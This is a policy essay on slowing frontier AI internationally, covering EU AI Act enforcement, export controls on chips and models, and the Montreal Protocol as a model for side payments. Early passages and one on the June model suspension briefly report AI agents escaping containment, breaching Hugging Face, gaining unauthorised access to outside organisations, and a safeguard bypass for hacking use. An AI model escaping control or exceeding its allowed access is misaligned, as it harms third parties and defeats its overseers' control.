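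Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of formal requests that the Commission sent in late August. One asked developers of advanced models about security, outside evaluation and monitoring. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published adequate summaries of their training data. Chinese companies were among the recipients, according to Arab48.

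The summer's accidents raised the question of whether the Act covers models that are not yet on the market. Besides OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face, an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during tests. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that the office found them insufficient and sent formal requests.

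Lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers such tests. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, has said that the rules cover a model's whole life cycle. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that they would apply once a model escaped and affected the EU market, as happened at Hugging Face.

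Even on the official's reading, the Commission can act only after something has gone wrong. A well-contained model that spends six months improving its successors inside a Californian laboratory would remain outside the Act, however dangerous the work. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports a broader argument from people familiar with the matter, who say the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. If the courts accepted that, developers might owe the EU some care before release, but the EU would still have no power to delay training.

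Bloomberg reported in early December that the Commission planned formal proceedings against both companies, possibly that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies. The Commission has shown that it will punish American companies, fining Google 890 million euros under a different law in July. But President Trump accuses the EU of using its technology laws against American firms, and an order to withdraw a leading model would provoke him far more than a request for documents would.

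### Models that reached Europe late or not at all

Developers have often handled European releases separately. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, examined 375 releases of language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. It found that 11 percent arrived later in the EU than in the United States or not at all, as did 7 percent in Britain. For Meta, the EU share was about 26 percent.

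Those percentages amount to 68 cases across the two markets. GovAI attributes 56 mainly to regulation, chiefly data protection law and its limits on training with personal data, and nine to other causes such as a shortage of computing power or poor support for local languages. It found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused any delay. GovAI relied on public sources and calls its attributions tentative. Companies have some reason to blame regulators for delays they would have had anyway, so 56 may be too high. The data also end before the Commission could enforce the Act, so they offer little evidence of how developers will respond to enforcement.

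Meta released its Llama 4 models everywhere except Europe in April 2025, and its chatbots came to WhatsApp, Messenger and Instagram in the EU 18 months after their American launch, according to TechRepublic's *EU AI Rules Delay Tech Rollouts*. Google's AI-written search summaries reached the EU nine months late, at first in only eight countries. A company can also release a model for some uses before others. Europeans waited 71 days for the web version of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, then the highest-ranked model, but European programmers could build applications with it from the first day.

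GovAI found that such delays became rarer. In the first five months of 2026, no publicly released model in its data reached the EU or Britain late, although companies gave some models only to selected organisations. European institutions had trouble getting access, and Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) reported in September that the EU had waited three months.

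Companies still release some products country by country. In September 2026 Apple launched an AI version of its assistant Siri but withheld it from iPhones, iPads and watches in the EU, while keeping it available in Britain. ITPro's *Apple launches 'privacy-first' AI upgrade to Siri* notes that the exact reasons are not public, but an analyst it quotes blames the closed design of Apple's systems. Apple evidently preferred to keep this design and make EU customers wait rather than change the product for everyone. This choice corresponds to the first row of the table in the example above.

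### China's conditions for entering its market

China also regulates AI at the point where it reaches the public. Its 2023 rules on generative AI apply to services offered to people on the mainland, including services run from abroad, and the authorities can block a foreign service that breaks them. Providers must complete tests and registration before launch. Afterwards, as Zhao told The Indian Express, they must police content, protect users and label what AI has generated.

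These conditions have kept out some foreign products. Apple withheld the new Siri in China as well, saying it was working through regulatory requirements. But China can put little pressure on the leading American developers by closing its market, because OpenAI and Anthropic already restrict access there. Although China's market is enormous overall, it is small for these companies on Bradford's test, and its rules give them no reason to train a model differently.

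China has more power over its own developers, who need domestic customers. Inspections cover training data and algorithms, so the conditions for launch can influence how these companies build a model, though those conditions concern content more than speed. Zhao points out that once a company publishes a model's weights, safeguards have to cover every product that uses a copy.

### What a closed market can slow

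A delay in one market costs a developer little. Suppose that Europe supplies a fifth of a company's revenue, that each model sells for a year, and that a European check takes three months. If the company sold nothing in Europe while it waited, it would lose a quarter of a fifth of its revenue, or 5 percent. Most customers would keep paying for the previous model, so the real loss would be smaller. No company would postpone a training run worldwide to avoid that loss. Europeans would gain time to prepare and to learn from accidents elsewhere, but they would go without the new model's benefits while they waited.

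To affect the pace of development, Europe would have to make market access depend on how models are trained. It already has a similar rule for cosmetics. Since 2013 the EU has barred products whose makers relied on new animal tests to show that they were safe, wherever the tests took place. It could likewise bar any model that its developer had used to build a successor before a set waiting period ended. Because a company trains one model for all its customers, any company that wanted to sell that model in Europe would have to delay the successor for every market.

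A developer could avoid such a rule by using its fastest model in its own laboratory, selling it to Americans, and offering Europe only a weaker one that met the conditions. The EU could respond by barring all the company's products unless it slowed all its training. In the example, a ban would put a fifth of the company's revenue at risk, compared with 3 percent for the largest fine. But European hospitals and businesses would lose their suppliers, and they might turn to open-weight models whose development nobody had slowed. The threat would be stronger if several large markets made it together, much as some treaties bar trade with countries that haven't joined.

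Rules imposed through access to a market spread information to other countries more easily than they spread delay. If the Commission makes a developer test a model for dangerous abilities or explain how its agents escaped, the Commission can warn other governments about what it learns, within the limits of commercial secrecy. European test results might bring the estimates of countries C and D closer together, but they would not change how much risk A and B each tolerate.

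## Rules imposed through control of supply

Europe's power over a developer ends once the developer can manage without European customers. A country that makes something developers need can slow them more directly by refusing to sell it, and it does not need the agreement of foreign companies or their governments. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022, and in June 2026 it tried to keep two American models from every foreigner.

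A government that wants to use this power first picks an input that the target needs and cannot easily make. It then requires a licence to export it, gets other producing countries to do the same, and stops buyers in third countries from reselling it to the target.

Getting other suppliers to join is often the hardest part of restricting supply. Suppose country B needs 100 chips a month and gets 60 from A, 30 from A's ally and 10 from its own factories. If A stops selling, B still gets 40, and the ally has good reason to expand production because B urgently needs more chips. If the ally stops too, B has only 10, but the ally loses sales to reduce a risk that may worry it less than it worries A.

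Imposing rules through control of supply works best when few countries make the input, the target would need years to replace it, and the goods are bulky or distinctive enough to track.

### The Western embargo on the Soviet bloc

From 1950 to 1994 a committee of Western governments called CoCom coordinated an embargo on the Soviet Union and its allies. Its members were most of NATO, Japan and, near the end, Australia. They had no treaty, but they agreed unanimously on lists of weapons, nuclear goods and civilian products with military uses, which each government enforced at home. All of them saw the Soviet Union as a threat, but they differed over how much trade they would give up to weaken it. In 1957 Britain dropped the stricter limits that then applied to China, and other members followed.

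The worst quarrel was over a pipeline to bring Siberian gas to Western Europe. West Germany, France and Italy wanted the gas and the orders for their factories. The Reagan administration thought the pipeline would earn Moscow hard currency and leave Europe open to blackmail. After Poland's government imposed martial law in December 1981, the administration barred American companies from supplying equipment. In June 1982 it extended the ban to their foreign subsidiaries and to foreign companies that built American designs under licence.

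European manufacturers had already signed contracts for turbines based on American designs. France ordered its companies to deliver, and Britain used a law against foreign interference in its trade to forbid several of its companies to obey the American ban. Washington punished companies that shipped, then lifted the sanctions in November 1982. Gas began to flow in 1984. The allies had assessed the same Soviet gas pipeline and reached opposite conclusions, and American farmers' continued grain sales to the Soviet Union worsened the disagreement.

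Companies could also secretly violate the controls. In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg, a Norwegian state arms maker, supplied a Leningrad shipyard with computer-controlled equipment for milling submarine propellers. CoCom's lists barred the equipment, so the exporters described it on official forms as a simpler type. An insider at a Japanese trading company exposed the sale, which became a public scandal in 1987. American officials claimed that the smoother propellers had made Soviet submarines much harder to hear, although the submarines had started getting quieter before the machines arrived. Congress later banned imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading arm for three years.

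### The nuclear suppliers

In May 1974 India tested a nuclear explosive made with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The next year seven supplier countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, began to agree on conditions for nuclear exports. The two rivals could cooperate because neither wanted more nuclear powers. The seven countries' organization, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, now has 48 members. They sell listed goods only to buyers who accept international inspections, and since 1992 they have generally required inspectors to cover all of a buyer's nuclear activities, including plants it built itself.

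The group works alongside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, which promises buyers more. Under it, countries without nuclear weapons agree never to acquire them and to accept inspections. In return, the treaty recognises their right to peaceful nuclear energy and commits its parties to the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment and knowledge. The nuclear powers also promise to negotiate towards disarmament. Many developing countries complained that the suppliers had narrowed this bargain by deciding among themselves what to withhold.

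Refusal to supply India slowed its nuclear programme but did not stop it. Canada ended its cooperation, and Indian engineers spent years completing and adapting Canadian reactor designs on their own. India never joined the treaty and tested weapons again in 1998. By 2008 its power reactors were running at roughly half capacity because of a uranium shortage.

In September 2008, after intense American lobbying, the suppliers exempted India from the requirement for full inspections. India promised to separate its civilian reactors from its military ones, open the civilian ones to inspectors and continue its moratorium on tests. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand pressed for stricter terms before agreeing. India thus kept its weapons and got much of the trade that other countries had given up nuclear weapons to get. China later built more reactors in Pakistan, which had also stayed outside the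 treaty.

Chip suppliers could copy the group's method by selling only to data centres that admit safety inspectors. Buyers would probably resent having no part in writing the conditions, as buyers of nuclear goods did, and would watch for exemptions for countries friendly to the United States.

### Encryption in the 1990s

Governments have found software much harder to withhold. Until 1996 American law treated strong encryption as a munition. In practice, the government allowed exports of mass-market software with keys of up to 40 bits, which its agencies could break. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, while the 128-bit keys that Netscape offered Americans have 2^88 times as many. In 1995 a French student broke a message from the export version of Netscape's browser in eight days, using his institute's spare computers.

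Foreigners could also get strong encryption without buying it from an American company. American programmer Phil Zimmermann released a free program called PGP in 1991, and it soon spread abroad. Its supporters later exported the source code as a printed book, which the export rules did not cover, and volunteers in Europe scanned it back into computers. By 1999, researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries. American companies were losing sales while the people the rules were aimed at encrypted their messages anyway, and in January 2000 the government removed most of the limits.

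Many websites, including some belonging to the US government, still supported the weak export mode in 2015, after the policy had ended. That year, researchers showed that attackers could use it to break supposedly secure connections.

### Chips and the machines that make them

AI depends on some inputs that resemble reactors and others that resemble PGP.

| Input | Few suppliers | Slow to replace | Easy to follow |
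|---|---|---|---|
| Machines for making advanced chips | Yes, mostly Dutch, Japanese and American | Yes | Yes, they are huge and need regular service |
| Advanced AI chips | Yes | Partly, since China makes weaker ones | Partly, since people smuggle them and rent them out |
| Models that run only on the developer's computers | Yes | Months, on current estimates | Yes, the developer can close an account |
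| Models with published weights | No | No | No |

The American company Nvidia designs the leading AI chips. TSMC makes them in Taiwan with equipment from several countries, including lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the most advanced type. The United States claims authority over many of these foreign goods through its foreign direct product rule, which requires an American licence for certain items made abroad with American technology, software or equipment.

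The pipeline sanctions of 1982 rested on a similar claim and collapsed within months. The chip rule has lasted longer, partly because advanced factories would struggle to replace their American tools. Washington also sought its allies' agreement. The Netherlands had withheld ASML's most advanced machines from China since 2019. In 2023, after talks with the Americans, it began to require export licences for some less advanced machines, and Japan began to require them for 23 types of equipment. Neither government named China in its rules.

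Allies still stand to lose money by supporting American controls. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that ASML expects about 20 percent of this year's revenue to come from China, and that congressional leaders have agreed to add three chip bills to the annual defence bill. One of them, the Match Act, would give American officials a period to negotiate tighter equipment limits with allies and then direct the officials to impose those limits abroad. If the talks failed, Washington would be giving orders to European companies against their governments' wishes, as it did in 1982.

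Resale has been the weakest point. Smugglers have moved chips through third countries, and Chinese companies have legally rented computing power from data centres in South-east Asia. On 1 December Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, conceded under oath that some of the company's chips had reached China, as The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* recounts. Another of the three bills, the Chip Security Act, would require exported chips to be trackable.

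The Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips on 16 November, as Trump began a trip to China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that an exporter needs a licence to send advanced chips to data centres anywhere in the world if it knows that the data centres will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies with Chinese headquarters or parents. The threshold equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

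The rule also covers chips that have already left America. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a foreign data centre needs American authorisation if it later starts renting these chips to Chinese customers above the threshold. Data centres that already do this have 90 days from 19 November to get a licence. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes that the rule includes remote access for training models that then go to Chinese companies, so these companies cannot easily avoid the limit by having someone else do the training.

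Exporters now also need licences to send the chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the customer is an American company that meets reporting requirements. A Brazilian hospital group with no Chinese connections may have to wait for US approval because Americans worry about China. Countries that tolerate evasion risk import restrictions, according to The Vanguard USA.

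These conditions cover who uses the chips and where, but do not require a buyer to test a model, admit evaluators or wait before training the next one. The United States has built much of the system that a chip suppliers' club would need, but uses it to stay ahead of China and has not attached safety conditions.

### The H200 sales

Washington has been willing to let China buy some useful chips. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers if the U.S. government received 25 percent of the revenue. The H200 is a generation behind Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which remained off limits. According to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*, officials had apparently concluded that selling an older chip could slow China's push for independence while preserving the American lead.

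The Atlantic Council's *Why exporting advanced chips to China endangers US AI leadership* objects that access to the best computing power had been America's one true advantage. It notes that the policy had already changed quickly that year. In April the administration announced a ban on sales of the weaker H20 chip, and in July it allowed them in exchange for a 15 percent share. China's internet regulator then told Chinese companies not to buy the chip.

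Beijing resisted the H200 as well. By May about ten Chinese companies had American permission to buy it, but none had received a chip. According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump says China is blocking Nvidia H200 purchases despite US approval*, Trump said that China "chose not to" approve the purchases because it wanted to develop its own chips. In July a Commerce official told Congress that shipments had begun but were very few, Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026) reports.

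American officials had been prepared to allow far more sales. Documents that the House Foreign Affairs Committee released on 19 November show approvals for 879,868 chips from Nvidia and its competitor AMD, about a quarter of the 3.4 million that the companies had asked to sell. The approved total is more than a thousand times the threshold in the new rule on rented chips. Approval does not guarantee a sale, but on these figures China's refusal seems to have limited the trade more than American caution did.

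The summit in Shenzhen that week left this policy in place. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said no further restrictions on older Nvidia chips were necessary, according to PBS News' *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). He told CNBC that the H200 was still the most advanced chip Chinese companies could buy, but Nvidia had already stopped shipping it, despite having licences.

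### Cutting off a model

The United States can also withhold a finished model. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could access its Mythos and Fable models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls it unprecedented. Such a letter binds only the company that receives it, so the department did not have to write a general rule or seek public comment.

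Officials worried about a way to bypass the safeguards that limited Fable 5's use for hacking. Anthropic described the problem as narrow and said it had not received detailed written evidence. The order covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Anthropic disabled both models for every customer, including Americans, without trying to separate users by nationality. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

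The department allowed specific trusted partners to have the models, and it ended the order on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026).

For 18 days, one government's judgement of a risk determined whether customers in any country could use two of the world's most capable models. Nobody had achieved this with encryption. It was possible here because Anthropic runs the models on computers it controls and had never published their weights. The government's order could not have recalled an open-weight model such as Moonshot's Kimi K3, and it did not stop Anthropic from training a successor.

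Customers abroad also learned that their access could end overnight, which gives their governments a reason to want their own models. The US government has no general rule for such cases. The November rule repealed a Biden administration classification for model weights that officials never enforced, so the government would probably need another letter to repeat the June order.

### Copying a model through its answers

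A rival that can't get a model's weights can still use distillation, which means training its own model on the stronger one's answers. Developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller versions, so the dispute is over distilling someone else's model without permission. In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In April the White House announced measures against unauthorized distillation.

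Export controls are poorly suited to stopping distillation, in which a rival trains its model on another model's answers, because those answers are the product being sold. A single question from a copier looks like a question from any programmer. Companies can check identities, limit the number of requests and hide a model's intermediate reasoning, but each measure also inconveniences honest customers. They cannot take back answers that a rival has already stored. It is also awkward for them to object to copying on moral grounds, since they trained their own models on enormous amounts of other people's writing, often without asking.

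How much the copying helps is uncertain. Like other kinds of diffusion, it helps a follower less as the gap closes. Stopping it would therefore lengthen America's lead but would not keep China from eventually building equally capable models.

### Whether denial makes a slowdown harder

The main objection to these controls is that they create the competitor they are supposed to hold back. Huang argues that shutting Nvidia out of China gives Huawei, the largest Chinese maker of AI chips, a protected home market where it can grow and improve. A forecast in The Korea Times' *Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump summit* (2026) supports him. It projects that Chinese suppliers will take nearly 80 percent of China's AI server market this year, while the foreign share will fall from 34 to 21 percent.

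Market share does not measure how much computing power China has, though. Suppose Chinese companies would install 100 units a year under free trade, 30 of them domestic, but only 60 under controls, 48 of them domestic. The domestic share rises from 30 to 80 percent and Chinese chipmakers sell 60 percent more, but the country installs 40 percent less computing power. Huang can therefore be right about Huawei even if the controls slow Chinese AI.

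Some evidence suggests that the export controls are slowing China's AI development. Z.ai reportedly postponed releases because it had less access to advanced chips, and supporters of the controls cite testimony to Congress that China's progress on chips has slowed. But the controls only partly explain China's shift to domestic chips, because Beijing turned away H20s and H200s that it could have had. A government so determined to build its own chip industry would probably protect Huawei even if American companies could sell China any chip.

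How long China takes to replace American chips with its own matters more than whether it eventually does. If China needs five years to match American chips, the controls can protect the extra year or two that Amodei wants, even though they eventually fail. They are much less useful for enforcing a permanent limit, because each year without American chips gives Chinese engineers more practice at making their own and leaves Washington with less to withhold.

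Supporters reply that a longer lead gives the United States room to slow down. In the simplified version of Gan's follower model, halving the speed of the follower's own research lengthens its catch-up time from 12 months to about 16. But Gan assumes that research speed rises with the square root of computing power, so halving it would require cutting the follower's research chips by three quarters. If chips get past the controls, the delay may be much shorter.

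The controls may also make China less willing to slow down. Country B in the earlier example raced mainly because it feared falling behind, and a rival that withholds chips gives it more reason to fear that. *Global Times* attacked Amodei's essay on this point. But recent diplomacy suggests the damage is limited. Chip controls hardly came up at the Washington summit in September. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told The Korea Times that Beijing had grown more comfortable with the existing controls as its own industry improved. In November, Trump and Xi still reached an unwritten understanding on military AI, days after the rule on rented chips. China may therefore be willing to talk despite the controls, but if it is comfortable with them, it will also offer less to have them removed.

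China can restrict supplies too. In October 2025 it announced broad controls on rare earths, metals that the electronics industry needs, and claimed authority over some foreign products that contain them. After Trump and Xi met, China suspended these controls for a year. Countries that restrict each other's supplies can agree to ease those restrictions for reasons unrelated to AI safety.

A longer lead makes an American slowdown safer but doesn't cause one, and the current bills could be mistimed. The third chip bill, the AI Overwatch Act, would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Most of the SAFE AI Act, the draft that would let a federal agency limit the growth of capabilities, would take effect only after 18 months. If Congress passed the chip bill this winter and the safety bill later, the ban's guaranteed 18 months would end before the agency could order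 anyone to slow down.

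## Paying less worried countries to join

A country that fears AI can also pay a less worried one to slow down. Economists call this a side payment, and it can be money, technology or market access. Because the other government must agree to the deal, it has less reason to evade it than a government cut off from chips does. But a payment works only if the worried country values the slowdown more than the other country values going ahead.

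Country B in the first section gains 8 from faster AI. Both countries put the chance of catastrophe at 5 percent, so B's development creates an expected loss of 5 for each of them. If B stops, it gives up 8 and avoids a loss of 5, so it needs at least 3 in return. A also avoids a loss of 5, so it would pay up to 5. Any payment between 3 and 5 leaves both better off.

Now suppose B puts the chance of catastrophe at only 2 percent. It thinks stopping would save it 2, so it needs at least 6 from A, but A still won't pay more than 5. The table shows what might close the gap.

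| Situation | Least B would accept | Most A would pay | Deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both estimate 5% | 3 | 5 | Yes |
| B estimates 2%, A 5% | 6 | 5 | No |
| The same, but staying out costs B 2 in lost trade | 4 | 5 | Yes |
| New evidence brings B to 4%, A stays at 5% | 4 | 5 | Yes |
| New evidence brings both to 3.5% | 4.5 | 3.5 | No |

The penalty for staying out works only if B believes A will impose it. Cutting off trade usually hurts both sides, and once B has refused the deal, A may decide that punishing B is not worth the harm to itself.

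Sharing evidence can also fail to produce a deal. With these gains and losses, a deal requires the two countries' estimates to add up to at least 8 percent. If A's estimate is 5 percent and B's is 2 percent, the total is 7, and it stays at 7 if they meet halfway. Sharing evidence therefore helps only if it raises B's estimate by at least one point more than it lowers A's.

B also has a reason to understate its worries. If it admits to an estimate of 5 percent, A knows it would accept a payment of 3. If it claims 3.5 percent, it can hold out for 4.5. But if it claims 2 percent, it loses a deal it wanted.

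### From spray cans to a treaty

The best precedent for such a deal is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer. In 1974 the chemists Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy the ozone that shields the earth from harmful sunlight. The United States used almost half of the world's CFCs.

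American consumers reacted to the theory that CFCs deplete the ozone layer before their government did. *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Sunstein, 2007) recounts that they soon cut their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half, although DuPont, the world's largest CFC producer, told senators that the theory was "purely speculative". In 1978 the government banned CFCs in all but essential sprays. People could easily picture the skin cancer that ozone loss might cause, and giving up aerosol sprays was a small sacrifice.

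European governments knew the same science but mostly settled for voluntary codes. Their publics were less interested, and Britain listened closely to Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), a large producer whose exports earned the country foreign exchange. Europe overtook the United States as the main source of CFC emissions. In 1983 the United States asked other countries to copy its aerosol ban, which would have cost Americans almost nothing. When the United States warned two years later that the ozone layer could suddenly collapse, European leaders accused it of "scare-mongering", much as China's foreign ministry accused Amodei of fearmongering.

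Better evidence weakened the European position. In 1985 scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica had fallen by 40 percent between 1957 and 1984. The next year an international review concluded that continued growth in CFCs would cause large ozone losses elsewhere.

Industry also changed its position. In 1986 DuPont, which had made progress with substitutes, supported an international freeze. Sunstein finds its reasons unclear, but notes that the earlier American rules had given American companies a head start on substitutes and left them with less to lose from a treaty. DuPont also wanted as many countries as possible to join, so that production would not move to those outside.

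A proposal can serve the interests of the country that makes it and still address a real danger. Europeans suspected that the Americans had secretly developed substitutes for CFCs and wanted an ozone treaty to create a market for them. That suspicion was at least partly reasonable, but the ozone hole was real. Chinese critics similarly suspect that pacing AI is a way to protect an American lead.

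When more than sixty countries met in Montreal in September 1987, the United States wanted to cut CFCs by 95 percent and the Europeans wanted a freeze. They agreed to halve CFCs by 1998. By 1990 the European Community was pressing for a faster timetable without having to be paid, and the British chemical company ICI had seen the commercial opportunity in substitutes. The treaty's members agreed to eliminate CFCs by 2000.

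### What the treaty was worth to the United States

The Reagan administration was divided until its economists compared costs and benefits. Sunstein reproduces the estimates of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), with money in billions of 1985 dollars:

| | No controls | United States acts alone | Montreal Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits to the United States | – | 1,373 | 3,575 |
| Costs to the United States | – | 21 | 21 |
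| Ozone loss by 2050 | 15.7% | 10.4% | 1.9% |
| Ozone loss by 2100 | 50% | 49% | 1.2% |

On these figures, the United States should have cut its CFCs even if no other country followed, so it was not in a prisoner's dilemma. But acting alone would mainly have postponed the damage, because production elsewhere would have grown. By 2100 the ozone layer would have been almost as thin as if no country had acted.

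Other countries' participation was thus worth another $2.2 trillion to Americans, which is the most the United States could sensibly have paid for it. The United States and other rich countries together paid about a thousandth of that. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, reports that contributions to the treaty's fund had reached $2.27 billion by July 2007.

The EPA's figures depend on counting millions of skin cancer deaths as far ahead as 2165. Sunstein also gives a rough global estimate, based on a Canadian study, that stops at 2060. It puts the benefits at about $1.1 trillion and the costs at $235 billion. Those benefits are less than a third of what the EPA expected for the United States alone. Both estimates favoured a treaty by a wide margin, so governments did not have to agree on which was right.

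### How China and India came to join

Poorer countries had less reason to restrict CFCs. They used few but expected to use more as more families bought refrigerators, and skin cancer mainly threatens people with light skin. China and India also argued that countries with less than a quarter of the world's people had produced more than 90 percent of its CFCs. Poorer countries resembled the version of B with the small expected loss, though their expected loss was small partly because the harm itself would be smaller for them, and not only because they thought it unlikely.

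The treaty at first let a developing country delay its cuts by ten years if it used less than 0.3 kilograms of the controlled substances per person, according to the 1987 text as printed in East Germany's legal gazette, Gesetzblatt der DDR (1989). This did not persuade China or India. In June 1990, members meeting in London agreed to create the Multilateral Fund, which compensates developing countries for the cost of complying. Rich countries pay into it according to the scale that the United Nations uses for its own budget, so their shares are settled in advance. Without such a rule, each would have had a reason to wait for the others to pay.

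The treaty also had a trade penalty. UNEP's *Article 4*, the official text of the trade rules, required every member to ban imports of the main CFCs from non-members, starting on 1 January 1990. Members could exempt a non-member that proved it kept to the same limits. The rule was therefore aimed at countries that went on producing CFCs freely.

China ratified the London changes to the Montreal Protocol on 14 June 1991, according to *Speaking Note*, a document about extending the treaty to Hong Kong. Chronicle India's *Ratification of Kigali Amendment to Montreal Protocol* gives 19 June 1992 as the date India became a party. A 1992 United Nations notice lists India's accession to the original treaty and to the London changes together, so India accepted the limits only once the fund came with them.

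India had been planning to make and use more CFCs. Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* attributes India's change of course to the promised payments and the shrinking number of countries it could hope to export to. Because the fund and the import bans began within a year of each other, nobody can say how well either would have worked alone.

China and India could perhaps have negotiated larger payments. *Who will win the ozone game?*, a game-theory analysis, argues that developing countries did not exploit their strong bargaining position over payments. Their participation was worth more than the cost of the fund, which supports this argument. The paper also finds that the ten-year delay made the agreement less stable.

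### Why the treaty enforces itself

There is no world government to force countries to keep treaties. Barrett, an economist, argues that an environmental treaty must therefore make countries want to join, make members want to comply, and require them to change their behaviour substantially. Meeting one or two of these conditions is easy. A treaty that requires nothing will attract every country, and one with harsh penalties may lead members to promise less so that they never face the penalties.

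The Montreal Protocol meets all three conditions. The fund covers a poor country's costs, so joining does not leave it worse off. The trade ban makes staying out expensive, and more so with each new member, because outsiders have fewer customers left. The threat of a ban is also credible, because members gain by carrying it out. When they stop buying from outsiders, they keep production from moving abroad and undoing their own cuts. According to Barrett, the threat worked without members ever having to impose the restrictions.

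He contrasts this with the 1997 Kyoto Protocol on climate change. A country that emitted 100 tonnes too much was supposed to cut an extra 130 tonnes in the next period. But it could refuse to accept a limit for that period unless the limit was generous enough to cancel the penalty, so in effect the penalty worked only if the country agreed to it.

Kyoto also shows how payments can go wrong. Russia and other former communist countries joined because they received more emission allowances than they needed, so their participation did not require them to cut emissions. Under a scheme that paid for cuts in developing countries, some makers of refrigerant gases could earn almost twice as much by destroying a by-product as by selling the gases, which gave them a reason to produce more of the by-product. A fund that paid countries to cancel large AI training runs would similarly reward them for planning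 runs that they could then cancel.

Barrett doesn't think trade threats will work everywhere. Harsher penalties are usually less credible, and a country that considers the treaty unfair may retaliate.

### Who would pay whom for slower AI

Researchers have proposed similar payments for AI, although they have been clearer about what to share than about who would pay. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) suggests sharing AI resources and technology to attract countries that are not at the frontier. It cites an argument that this might also appeal to the leading countries by increasing their share of the world market. It also describes proposals for an international laboratory for joint AI research.

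In practice, the United States and its companies, perhaps with China, would provide most of the computing power and cheap access to existing models offered to countries such as India, Brazil and Kenya. In return, those countries would limit large training runs on their territory and refuse to host developers trying to escape limits elsewhere.

Offering less worried countries access to AI in return for joining could be good value. Once a company has trained a model, it can serve a Kenyan hospital for far less than Kenya would have to spend to train its own. But these countries have no frontier developers to restrain, so the payment would close off places where training might move, but it wouldn't slow any developer now close to the frontier. If governments counted the signatures as progress, the signatures would resemble Kyoto's surplus allowances, which countries could sell without cutting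 their emissions.

The payment that matters most for the pace of AI would go to China, and it is hard to find a suitable currency:

- **Chips** would help Chinese developers train stronger models, which is what the payment is supposed to delay. The Multilateral Fund paid factories to replace CFCs, and nobody would have offered them equipment for making more. Chips might work as payment if they stayed in data centres where inspectors could check that customers used them only to run existing models. Even then, Beijing has turned down H200s that it could have bought.
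- **Money** would have to come from a Congress that has just hardened towards China, for a country that can afford its own AI programme.
- **Safety research** costs the payer little and lowers its own risk. Gan models a 36-month pause by both countries and finds that the chance of catastrophe falls from 2.3 to 1.6 percent if the follower also does as much safety research as the leader. But a government that thinks catastrophe is remote will not give up much to prevent it.

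A penalty for staying out is easier to design than a payment for joining. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that a coalition of countries respond to open violations first with diplomacy and economic sanctions. Where trade law allows, members could also refuse to sell chips to outsiders or to buy their AI services. The United Arab Emirates, whose planned data centres depend on American chips, would find a threat to withhold them hard to ignore.

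Threatening restrictions would have less effect on China, because Washington has already imposed most of them. Washington could offer to lift them if China joined, but that brings back the problem of offering chips as an incentive.

Enforcement would also be harder than it was for CFCs. The Montreal Protocol's members intended to ban goods that non-member countries had made using CFCs, even if the goods no longer contained any, but experts concluded that this was not feasible. An AI treaty would face the same difficulty on a much larger scale. Customs officers could stop a shipment of chips, but they could not tell whether a foreign engineer had used a forbidden model to design a car part.

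### Shared evidence

Evidence did more than money to change European minds about ozone, and some proposals aim for a similar effect with AI. *The Closing Window* (2026) recommends that the United States and China tell each other where their major AI data centres are and how capable their internal models are. Each could then judge whether the other was approaching something dangerous. But a country that discovered it was further behind than it had thought might race harder.

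In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) considers letting a council of experts decide when limits on AI can safely end. He warns that governments might reject its judgement because they weigh the dangers differently, with one worried about unemployment and another about AI systems escaping control. He also suggests surveying experts in the United States and China about the risks, though he expects contradictory answers for now.

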